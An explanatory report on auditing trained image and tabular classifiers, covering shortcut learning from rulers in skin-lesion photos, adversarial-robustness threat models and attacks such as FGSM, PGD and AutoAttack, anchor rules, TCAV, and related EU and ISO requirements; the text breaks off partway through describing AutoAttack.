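# Auditing a Trained Classifier with Adversarial Examples, Anchor Rules and Concept Activation Vectors

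## What an audit of a trained classifier adds to a test score

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a mole. An auditor checks claims about a trained classifier against evidence and reports the results to someone who relies on it. The usual evidence is a test score, the share of examples it wasn't trained on that the classifier gets right. Auditors can add three checks. They can search for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed within agreed limits so that the model answers wrongly. They can look for an anchor, a rule such that the model nearly always gives the same prediction when the rule holds. They can also use testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures whether the score for a class responds to a concept that a person can name,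 such as a zebra's stripes.

### How a classifier reaches a prediction

The input reaches the model as a list of numbers. A colour photograph 380 pixels wide and 380 high, the size that Attia and Mukherjee (2026) use in *CAMEO*, a study of skin-lesion classifiers, amounts to 433,200 numbers, three for each pixel. From these the model computes one score per class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the predicted class. Many models then apply a function named softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

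p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 2.0 for "benign" and 0.5 for "malignant" give 0.82 and 0.18, so the prediction is "benign". The formula does not ensure that the model is right in 82 of 100 such cases, even though 0.82 looks like a probability.

Nobody writes the path from pixels to logits by hand. Developers start from a training set, a collection of images with known diagnoses, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the predictions match the diagnoses as often as possible. Afterwards they count correct answers on a test set, which consists of images that played no part in the training, because a model can do well on familiar images simply by having stored their answers. For n test images x_i with correct labels y_i, and with f(x_i) for the predicted class,

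accuracy = (1/n) Σ_i 1[f(x_i) = y_i],

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

### What the average leaves out

A high average score can hide a total failure on one group of inputs. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). A program that always answered "benign" would be right on 89 per cent of those images and miss every cancer. Medical studies therefore report sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the model correctly identifies, and specificity, the same share for benign lesions. Each is still an average over a group, so a fault that affects one lesion in a thousand barely changes it, and a test set of a few hundred images may contain no examples of the fault.

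A test score also cannot show whether a classifier relies on a spurious correlation, where a feature goes with the right label in the training data without being a sound reason for it. More test images of the same kind would not fix this. Clinicians often lay a small ruler beside a lesion to record its size, and Attia and Mukherjee point out that they measure the lesions that worry them. Rulers therefore appear more often in photographs of cancers, for a reason that has nothing to do with how a cancer looks. In what they call a very rough count, Rieger and colleagues found some kind of measure in 13 per cent of the cancerous images and 5 per cent of the benign ones. If those rates hold across their collection, about 23 per cent of the images with a ruler show a cancer, against about 10 per cent of those without one. Training rewards correct answers whatever they are based on, so it rewards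 a model for using the ruler. Heatmaps that mark the pixels with the most influence on a prediction suggest that their networks did learn the correlation, even though it was weak.

A well-known model had the same flaw. Researchers at Stanford University trained it on nearly 130,000 images, and it matched 21 board-certified dermatologists on unseen images with biopsy-proven diagnoses. One of those researchers, the dermatologist Roberto Novoa, told Dermatology Times in *The artificial brain as doctor* (2018) that the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion cancer when a ruler was present, because images with rulers in the dataset were more often malignant. A test set from the same sources as the training set contains the same correlation, so the shortcut raises the test score too. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) make the general point in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*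 that ordinary training does nothing to stop a model from using only spurious cues, and that such a model can score well on data like its training data and arbitrarily badly elsewhere.

Two models can get the same score for different reasons. About half of the benign ISIC images show a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. Rieger and colleagues trained one network on all the training images and another only on those without patches. The second network could not have learned that a patch means "benign", but heatmaps showed that the first gave weight to the patches. On the full test set, both reached an AUC of 0.93, which is the probability that a random malignant image gets a higher malignancy score than a random benign one. On test images without patches, they reached 0.88 and 0.87. A hospital could hardly have told from these figures which network used the patches.

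In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested how a ruler in the image affects a commercial network with market approval for recognising melanoma. They took images of 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) and made six copies of the set, each with a different manufacturer's scale bar superimposed. On the plain images, the network's sensitivity was 87.0 per cent and its specificity 87.9 per cent, which means that it cleared 94 of the 107 moles. With four of the six scale bars, specificity fell to between 0 and 43.9 per cent. At 0 per cent, the network called every harmless mole a melanoma. Sensitivity hardly changed, so a clinic that checked only for missed melanomas would not have noticed the extra false alarms.

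The lesions were the same in all seven sets, so the scale bars must account for the change. Two of the six bars did not significantly lower the network's specificity, and the experiment does not show how the network acquired the weakness. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of how such weaknesses arise. They pasted an artificial microscope lens into a chosen share of the melanoma images in a training set, from none to 90 per cent, and trained a network on each version. The larger the share, the more the network's accuracy depended on the lens.

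### Layers, activations and gradients

The skin-lesion models above are all neural networks, which compute their logits in stages. Each stage is a layer. It takes in a list of numbers and puts out another, and the next layer works on that. Rieger and colleagues write the whole chain as

f(x) = softmax(g_L(g_{L−1}(… g_2(g_1(x))))),

with g_1 as the first layer and g_L as the last, whose output is the logits. (In this formula f(x) stands for the full list of softmax values; the predicted class is the largest of them.) The numbers that a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Early layers of an image network tend to respond to edges and later ones to shapes and whole objects, though the progression is rarely so tidy.

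An activation can correspond to something a person would recognise. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that unit 403 of a skin-lesion network responded to the measurement scale bar, and that the network used this unit slightly more for "melanoma" than for its other classes. Many concepts are represented by a pattern across many units rather than by a single one. A layer with 512 activations can be treated as a space with 512 dimensions, in which each image is a point. If images with rulers lie mostly to one side of the images without them, "more ruler" is a direction in that space, and TCAV depends on finding such a direction.

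A gradient measures how fast an output changes as the numbers it depends on change. If raising one pixel value by 0.01 raises the melanoma logit by 0.03, the rate of change for that pixel is 3. The gradient is the list of these rates for all the pixels. Developers use gradients during training to decide which way to adjust each weight, and an auditor who can see inside the finished model can use them to examine its predictions. The gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels shows which small changes to the image would change the prediction, and many searches for adversarial examples follow it. The gradient of the same logit with respect to a layer's activations shows whether moving those activations slightly towards the concept "ruler" would raise the melanoma logit, and TCAV uses this information. Both gradients are accurate only for small changes, so they are a poor guide to what happens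 when somebody lays an actual ruler across the picture.

### What makes a test into an audit

*Audit* is an accounting term that writers on AI use with varying strictness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to provide assurance that stated information is accurate or that applicable standards are being met. This report covers only the audit of a trained classifier. *Audit Cards* (2025) separates the audit of a model from audits of governance and of applications, and uses *evaluation* for the test that runs inside the audit. In that usage, a heatmap or an accuracy figure is the result of an evaluation, and it becomes audit evidence once someone uses it to check a claim, such as "this model judges the lesion and ignores the ruler".

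A hospital about to buy the model, a regulator deciding whether to approve it, or the developer's own board may rely on the audit's findings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists checking the designers' claims among the purposes of an audit, alongside regulatory compliance, certification, monitoring internal practice and finding vulnerabilities. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) warns that an audit that draws only on technical developers may miss problems that others recognise, and calls for experts to take part before the scope, the test plan and the criteria for an acceptable result are settled. For example, a dermatology nurse can explain why the ruler lies next to worrying lesions, which a programmer could not learn from the model's weights.

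The auditor's independence also matters, because a developer can run all of these checks privately and publish only the favourable results. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out a procedure in which the auditor settles what is under examination, reviews the documents that the organisation submits and forms an initial opinion. The auditor then verifies the submission before reaching a final opinion. The organisation may, for instance, have to show the computation behind a bias test it has reported. However, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI systems fit together with their surroundings, found that most had no external, independent auditor and looked more like evaluations than formal audits. Someone who receives an "audit report" should therefore ask who chose the tests and who ran them.

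### Three checks and the claims they test

An adversarial search tests the worst-case claim that no allowed change to an input makes the model's answer wrong. The threat model, which defines the allowed changes, must be agreed on before the search. One successful change refutes the claim for that input, but a failed search is much weaker evidence in its favor, since a better search might have succeeded. Test accuracy has no bearing on the claim because it is measured only on unaltered images.

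An anchor explains one prediction by giving sufficient conditions for it. When those conditions hold, the model nearly always makes the same prediction, whatever the rest of the input looks like. For the skin-lesion model, an auditor might find that the answer stays "malignant" as long as the strip of image containing the ruler is kept, even when other parts of the picture change. This would count heavily against the model's prediction for that photograph, but it would not show that the ruler was necessary, since the lesion alone might have produced the same answer. It also would not show how the model treats other photographs.

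TCAV tests a claim about how sensitive a classifier is to a concept across a whole class. The auditor names a concept, gathers examples with and without it, and measures the share of images in a class for which a small step towards the concept raises that class's score. In the example, the concept is "ruler" and the class is "malignant". TCAV tests only the concepts the auditor chooses, so it would not have identified rulers if nobody had suspected them.

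A model can pass one check and fail another. A model that relies heavily on rulers might pass an adversarial search limited to changes too faint to see, because adding or removing a ruler would exceed that limit. A model that does not rely on rulers may still change its answer when a faint pattern of noise is added. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* therefore calls for audits that use several methods to include a protocol explaining how the results together support the conclusion.

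The conditions in an anchor rule refer to features of the input itself, such as a column in a table, a word in a sentence or a region of a picture. Anchors therefore don't test for concepts, as TCAV does. Finding an anchor only requires sending the model inputs and reading its predictions. TCAV also requires examples of the concept and access to the activations in the model's layers.

### The Turing Institute's catalogue

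The Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, includes both in its catalogue of assurance techniques. Audits are part of *assurance*, which the British government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* describes as building confidence in AI systems by measuring, evaluating and communicating whether they meet criteria such as regulations and standards. The catalogue accompanies a software tool for writing assurance cases, which are structured, graphical arguments that a system adheres to some principle, according to the Alan Turing Institute and University of York's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*. The Alan Turing Institute's *Technique Evaluation* defines a technique as a method or tool that generates tangible evidence for such an argument. Its criteria for admitting a technique include whether developers, auditors and regulators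 can understand the output.

The catalogue sorts its techniques by the goal they serve. In the April 2026 copy, the Alan Turing Institute's *Categories* page listed 39 under explainability, 52 under reliability and 3 under security, among other goals. The Institute's *Adversarial Robustness Testing* gives examples under safety and security, including road signs that an attacker has modified and loan applications with small false details. The entries for anchors and concept activation vectors both give examples under explainability and transparency, which helps to explain why people group the two. The leading example in *Concept Activation Vectors* is close to the ruler problem, with an auditor checking whether a model that reads chest X-rays depends on characteristics of the tumour or on the type of scanner.

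The Alan Turing Institute's entry for anchors says that their conditions "guarantee" a prediction, but also that they hold at least 95 per cent of the time, which allows for exceptions. Two of its three sample rules, for diagnosing an infection and for a hiring decision, hold only 92 and 89 per cent of the time. The Institute also presents the hiring rule as something an auditor can check for fairness, although it lists as a limitation that anchors explain individual cases and give no insight into the model's overall behaviour. A rule that explains one applicant's success can show an auditor where to look, but a claim about how the model treats applicants in general needs evidence from many of them.

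## Setting the terms of an adversarial test

The claim that a classifier "withstands adversarial examples" is too vague to test. The threat model has to state which changes are allowed, what the attacker wants and what the attacker knows about the model. For the skin-lesion classifier, the auditor and the developer might agree on the claim that, for at least 60 per cent of malignant photographs, no change of up to 8/255 per pixel value turns the answer into "benign". Every part of that claim is a choice, and the same model can pass or fail depending on what they choose.

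### The attacker's goal, knowledge and queries

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, voluntary guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A search for adversarial examples tests for what they call evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to a trained model. It doesn't test for poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, or for attacks that extract private information from the model.

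An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). If a model sorts lesions into seven types, an untargeted attack on a photograph of a melanoma succeeds when the model gives any of the other six answers. A targeted attack has fewer ways to succeed, so a developer who reports only the targeted success rate can make a model look stronger than it is. The hospital may care about whether the model mistakes a cancer for something benign, because a patient whose melanoma is classified as another cancer still gets a biopsy, while one whose melanoma is classified as a harmless mole goes home. The auditor could therefore use a criterion between the two and count any switch from a malignant type to a benign one as a success for the attacker.

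The terms of the test also include what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and a grey-box attacker has something in between, such as the architecture without the weights. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and say the main reason to study white-box ones is to test against the worst case. That reason holds even if no outsider has seen the weights, because weights can leak, and an attacker can train a substitute model, craft adversarial examples on it with full access, and try them on the real one.

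For a black-box attacker, the threat model should also specify the number of queries allowed and what the classifier returns. The search is harder when the attacker sees only the predicted class rather than the scores for each class. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques can succeed with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. A limit of 50 images a day per customer would delay such an attacker by about three weeks, or by one day if the attacker opened 20 accounts. A query limit does even less against an attacker with a substitute model, who does most of the searching on that model.

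### Norms and the perturbation budget

Write x for the list of d numbers that make up an image, and δ for the list of changes to them, so that the altered image is x + δ. A norm condenses δ into a single size. Two norms are in common use:

L-infinity: ‖δ‖_∞ = max_j |δ_j|

L2: ‖δ‖_2 = √(Σ_j δ_j²)

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one number. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images as points in d-dimensional space. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the threat model allows, and the norm ball is the set of all changes within that budget.

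Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software commonly divides it by 255 before passing it to the model. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, each stored value may rise or fall by up to 8. A red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, while a value of 250 may fall to 242 but rise only to 255. In a photograph of 380 by 380 pixels, the attacker may change all 433,200 values at once, choosing the direction of each separately.

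*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers by robustness, sets the L-infinity budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and at 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Its L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and an attacker could use the whole L2 budget to move one of them by 127 steps out of 255, or spread it evenly and move each by about 2.3 steps. The L-infinity budget rules out the first attack but lets the attacker move every number by 8 steps. A model's result under one norm therefore doesn't determine its result under the other.

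The effect of an L2 budget also depends on the size of the image. A budget of 0.5 spread evenly over 433,200 pixel values changes each by about a fifth of a step, and saving the file would round the attack away. A budget is therefore incomplete without the norm, the scale of the pixel values and the resolution. The auditor should also record whether the attacker acts before or after the software resizes the photograph.

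A norm ball fairly describes what an attacker can do with a digital file, such as a photograph uploaded to a remote diagnosis service, if the changes must be too faint for a person to notice. It also allows two models to be compared on the same terms. Croce and colleagues use budgets from earlier research, small enough that the correct label should stay the same. They call robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient. It is not sufficient because a change can exceed the budget and still go unnoticed. No dermatologist would notice if a photograph were shifted one pixel to the left, but some values along the edge of a dark hair on pale skin would change by 100/255 or more, far outside a budget of 8/255.

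### Text, tables and cameras

In text, an attacker replaces, adds or removes characters and words. A single word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as "not" does in "I would not recommend this clinic", so limiting the number of edits is not enough. The altered text must also keep its meaning. The International Organization for Standardization's draft standard on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, suggests swapping neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors, or adding a random web address to the end of a social-media post, and checking that the output does not change (ISO, 2025). Replacing words with synonyms is more likely to change the meaning, since few synonyms are exact. The auditor should have people read a sample of the successful attacks without seeing the original label, and discard those that they would now label differently.

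In a table, the fields constrain one another. Suppose a loan application lists an income of 40,000 euros, debts of 10,000 euros and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.25. If the attacker raises the income to 44,000 euros and leaves the debts unchanged, the ratio has to fall to 0.227. An attack that lowers the ratio to 0.15 without changing the other two fields produces an impossible application. Individual fields also have limits, since the applicant cannot change their date of birth and an income cannot be negative. Vassilev and colleagues describe two studies of network security classifiers in which attack methods designed for images produced infeasible examples when the researchers applied them unchanged.

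A single ε for all columns of a table makes little sense. If the developer scales every column from 0 to 1, a change of 0.03 might mean 3,000 euros of income or more than two years of age. The threat model should therefore list which fields an attacker can change, the range for each, and the formulas that link them. It should also distinguish false statements from real changes. An applicant can misreport an income in a minute, but paying off a debt takes money, and someone who has paid it off may deserve the better score.

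An attacker targeting a deployed camera usually changes the scene rather than the image file. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. The attacker can change the area under such a patch as much as they like, so the threat model limits the patch's size and position instead of the strength of the change. The patch also has to work at different distances and angles and in different lighting. The scale bars that confused the commercial melanoma network also belong in this category, although nobody meant them as an attack.

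Evidence from real fraud suggests that many attackers don't use optimised noise. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification, using methods that included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. In a study that Vassilev and colleagues summarise, researchers examined 4,600 web pages for which a commercial phishing detector's output was uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. However, this sample would have missed any optimised attack that made the detector give a wrong answer with high confidence.

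Some threats involve no attacker. *RobustBench* ranks models separately on common corruptions, which are visible image changes that can occur naturally. It averages accuracy over corruption types and severities because no attacker is searching for the worst one. How a classifier performs on photographs from an unfamiliar camera or clinic is a separate question, which an auditor can answer only by collecting such photographs. A hospital that fears poor lighting more than sabotage should spend its testing budget on lighting first.

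### Robust accuracy and the pass mark

Once the auditor has fixed the set of allowed changes, Δ, the quantity to measure is the robust accuracy. For n test inputs x_i with correct labels y_i,

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σ_i 1[f(x_i + δ) = y_i for every δ in Δ].

An input counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed change. "No change" is one of those, so an input that the model gets wrong from the start counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. Nobody can try every change, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is intractable in general. An attack tries some of the changes. The share of inputs that survive it is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. (A certificate, which is a proof for a single input, bounds the figure from below.)

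Suppose that 620 of 1,000 test photographs survive. The auditor reports 62 per cent. If the photographs are a random sample of those the claim covers, the usual formula gives the sampling error at 95 per cent confidence:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) ≈ 0.030

The measured robust accuracy is 62 per cent, plus or minus 3 points. With 100 photographs the margin would be 9.5 points, and a margin of 1 point would require about 9,000. The margin covers only the random variation from choosing photographs. If the attack was too weak, the true robust accuracy could be far below 59 per cent.

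The auditor should also state the denominator. If the model classified 900 of the 1,000 photographs correctly before the attack and 620 of those remain correct after it, the result is 62 per cent of all photographs but 69 per cent of those it first got right. The second figure is also useful, but it isn't robust accuracy. Averages over classes can mislead, as they can in ordinary testing. If one photograph in ten shows a cancer, a sample of 1,000 contains about 100 cancers, and the margin of error for that group is again more than 9 percentage points. To support a claim about melanomas, the auditor should draw a larger sample of them.

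The ISO draft requires a threshold before the assessment begins, with reasons based on the task, the setting and established good practice, but it gives no numbers. Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk, because it depends so much on the application. The harm that a successful attack would do and the performance of existing models can both guide the choice. In a 2021 version of the *RobustBench* ranking, the best model for CIFAR-10 classified 92.23 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was at most 66.56 per cent. Every model in the ranking would have failed a test that required 90 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255. That may be right if an attack could kill people, but the parties should know this before they sign.

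They also need a rule for close results. If the pass mark is 60 per cent, 620 survivors out of 1,000 is inconclusive, because the margin of error extends down to 59 per cent. An auditor who wants the whole margin above the mark needs at least 630 survivors. At 560, the whole margin is below the mark and the model has clearly failed. A pass applies only to the attacks the auditor ran, so the agreement should also set a minimum standard of attack and allow the auditor to add stronger ones.

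### What each level of access permits

The auditor's access during the test need not match the attacker's knowledge in the threat model. An auditor may use the weights to find weaknesses that an outsider would need months to discover. How much the developer discloses determines which of the three checks the auditor can run.

| The auditor can see | Adversarial search | Anchors | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
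| Predicted class only | Yes, with the most restricted methods | Yes | No |
| Scores for each class | Yes, and the search can estimate gradients | Yes | No |
| Weights, activations and gradients | Yes, with all methods | Yes | Yes |

*RobustBench* contains some evidence on how much the first column depends on access. Another public ranking tested models with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class. Croce and colleagues considered RayS among the best attacks of that kind, but the robust accuracy figures it produced still tended to be too high, even compared with those the models' own developers had published. An auditor who could see only the predicted class could therefore have passed models that would fail under a white-box attack.

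*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries provide concrete evidence about the system itself, work for any type of model, and show how the system would behave in practice. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more, because access to a model's inner workings permits stronger attacks and closer interpretation. The two positions are compatible, and for the three checks here, the RayS results and TCAV's access requirements support Casper and colleagues.

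Developers have reasons to refuse to share a model's weights. The weights may be their most valuable asset, and anyone with a copy can prepare white-box attacks at leisure. A model trained on medical records may also reveal something about the patients. Restricting an auditor to queries reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks that extract information about a model or its training data through queries alone. TCAV allows a compromise because it needs only one layer's activations and the gradients of a class score with respect to them. The developer could compute both on its own machines and give the auditor the results. The auditor would then need some way to confirm that the results came from the model on sale.

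### What European law and the standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, text as of April 2026) requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. It mentions adversarial examples by name and requires technical measures to address them "where appropriate". The article treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity issue and covers errors and faults in a separate paragraph on robustness. Researchers use "robustness" for both, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte and colleagues, 2025) does.

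Article 15 sets no norm, budget or pass mark. It requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but that requirement does not mention robust accuracy. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues found shortcomings in these provisions and meant their analysis to inform that work. Until the work produces definite benchmarks or methods, a developer who claims to comply with Article 15 tells the buyer little about which attacks the model can resist.

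These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit checks and recruitment. For products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, which would normally be the date for a skin-lesion classifier. The delay was partly due to late harmonised standards, but the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. A system on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities.

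NIST's taxonomy creates no legal duty. The 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, is still current, and its publication page lists one error that has not yet been corrected.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) is a technical report surveying existing methods, and Part 2 (ISO, 2023) is a published standard on formal methods for proving robustness. Part 3, on statistical methods, is the draft that contains the rule on thresholds. In June 2026 ISO listed it as under development, with the vote on the draft closed, so its wording may still change. The draft measures adversarial robustness as the share of inputs that a model misclassifies under a fixed maximum perturbation, which is 38 per cent in the example of 620 survivors. It lists the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes only a single step along the gradient, among the suitable attacks.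 A developer could therefore meet the draft's wording with a weak attack and report a low failure rate for a fragile model.

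## Searching for adversarial examples

Successful searches for adversarial examples choose the direction of every small change so that the effects add up. Adding random noise within the budget is the simplest method, but it rarely changes the classifier's answer. A linear model shows how much difference the choice of direction makes.

### A linear model worked by hand

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 features by a weight and adds up the results. It answers "malignant" if the total is above zero and "benign" otherwise. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and one photograph of a melanoma scores 0.6. The threat model lets an attacker change each feature by up to ε = 0.1. To push the score down, the attacker lowers every feature that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every feature that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each change takes 0.001 off the score, and together they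 take off

ε × Σ_j |w_j| = 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1.0.

The score falls from 0.6 to −0.4 and the answer becomes "benign", although no feature has moved by more than 0.1.

If the attacker instead chose each direction at random, most of the changes would cancel out. The total would typically be about 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03, so a fall of 0.6 would be a 19-standard-deviation event. The gap widens with more features, because the effect of well-chosen changes grows in proportion to the number of features, while the effect of random changes grows only with its square root. In a photograph with 433,200 pixel values and a budget of 8/255, weights averaging 0.00005 would be enough to move the score by 0.68.

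For a linear model, this search is exact. With ε = 0.05, the score could fall only to 0.1, so the auditor would know that no allowed change switches this photograph's label to "benign". If the search fails on a neural network, such a change may still exist.

### The fast gradient sign method

Researchers first found adversarial examples for neural networks with a slower method. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image, by L2 norm, that would make a network give a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method. They found a close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced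 accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still about 50%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and turned the linear calculation into an attack that needs only one gradient. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

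x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y)).

L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. It is usually the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax value of the correct class. This loss is 0.20 when p_y is 0.82 and 1.71 when p_y is 0.18. ∇_x L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only its direction, up or down, for each pixel. On a linear model, FGSM makes exactly the changes worked out above. With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6 to 99 per cent. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images.

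The linear explanation of adversarial examples has held up less well than FGSM, the attack based on it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. Many tiny changes to the input still add up as they do in the linear model, but a single step can fail to produce an adversarial example if the slope of the loss changes partway through the step.

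FGSM can miss an adversarial example within its budget, as a made-up case shows. Let δ be the distance moved in the attack direction, and let the margin be the score of the correct class minus that of its nearest rival. The margin starts at 0.35 and falls by 0.10 for every 0.01 of δ until δ reaches 0.04, where it is −0.05. It then rises at the same rate. Any δ between 0.035 and 0.045 gives a wrong answer. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM moves in one step to δ = 0.1, where the margin is 0.55, so the auditor would record the prediction as more secure than it was at the start.

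### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For an L-infinity budget, the procedure is:

1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to every pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step size, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
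4. Return any pixel that has left the budget, or the valid range of pixel values, to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of iterations, then restart from a new random point.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one iteration as

x^(t+1) = Π(x^(t) + α · sign(∇_x L(x^(t), y))),

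where Π is the projection. Take a pixel whose stored value may range from 112 to 128. If it starts at 125 and the step size is 2, one upward step takes it to 127 and the next to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. The photograph counts as a failure for the model if any restart produces a wrong answer.

The step size can determine whether the search succeeds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a common setting, with a step size α of a quarter of ε, 20 iterations and three restarts. In the made-up case, α is 0.025. A search that starts at δ = 0 moves to 0.025, where the margin is 0.10, and then to 0.05, where the margin is 0.05. There the slope points the other way, so the search returns to 0.025 and keeps alternating between these two points, however many iterations it runs. Halving the step would help, because a move from 0.05 to 0.0375 lands where the margin is −0.025.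 Restarts would also help. About 40 per cent of random starting points lead to a step inside the vulnerable range, so three restarts would succeed about 78 per cent of the time.

PGD restarts can agree with one another and still miss an adversarial example, because every restart can fail in the same way. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the loss levelled off after a few iterations, at very similar values every time. They conjectured that no other attack that relies only on gradients would do much better, though they conceded that isolated peaks of higher loss could exist. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) examines four images that withstood PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts, and reports that an attack aimed at particular wrong classes succeeded on all four.

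### How the choice of loss can hide an adversarial example

Multiplying a classifier's logits by 100 leaves its prediction for every image the same, because the larger logit is still larger. In the earlier example, the logits of 2.0 for "benign" and 0.5 for "malignant" become 200 and 50. The softmax value of "benign" is now so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy contains a factor of about 10^−65, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a gradient-based attack fails although adversarial examples exist.

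Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this effect in a published model by Atzmon and colleagues. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

Their remedy is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

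Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 4.0 and the next two have 3.0 and 1.0, the loss is −1/3. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the loss, so rescaling them can't make the gradient vanish. The loss is positive only when the model misclassifies the input.

Croce and Hein also replaced the fixed step size. Their Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks progress at set iterations, such as 22, 41, 57 and 70 in a run of 100. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising, and then continues from the best point so far. On 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84 per cent under the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00 under Auto-PGD with the same loss,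 and 48.53 under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. Changing the loss therefore mattered much more than changing the step size, and an auditor with a weak attack would probably gain more from a different loss than from ten times the iterations.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined these parts into AutoAttack, a package that runs four attacks with fixed settings. The first is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, which tries to cause any misclassification. The second is Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, which targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

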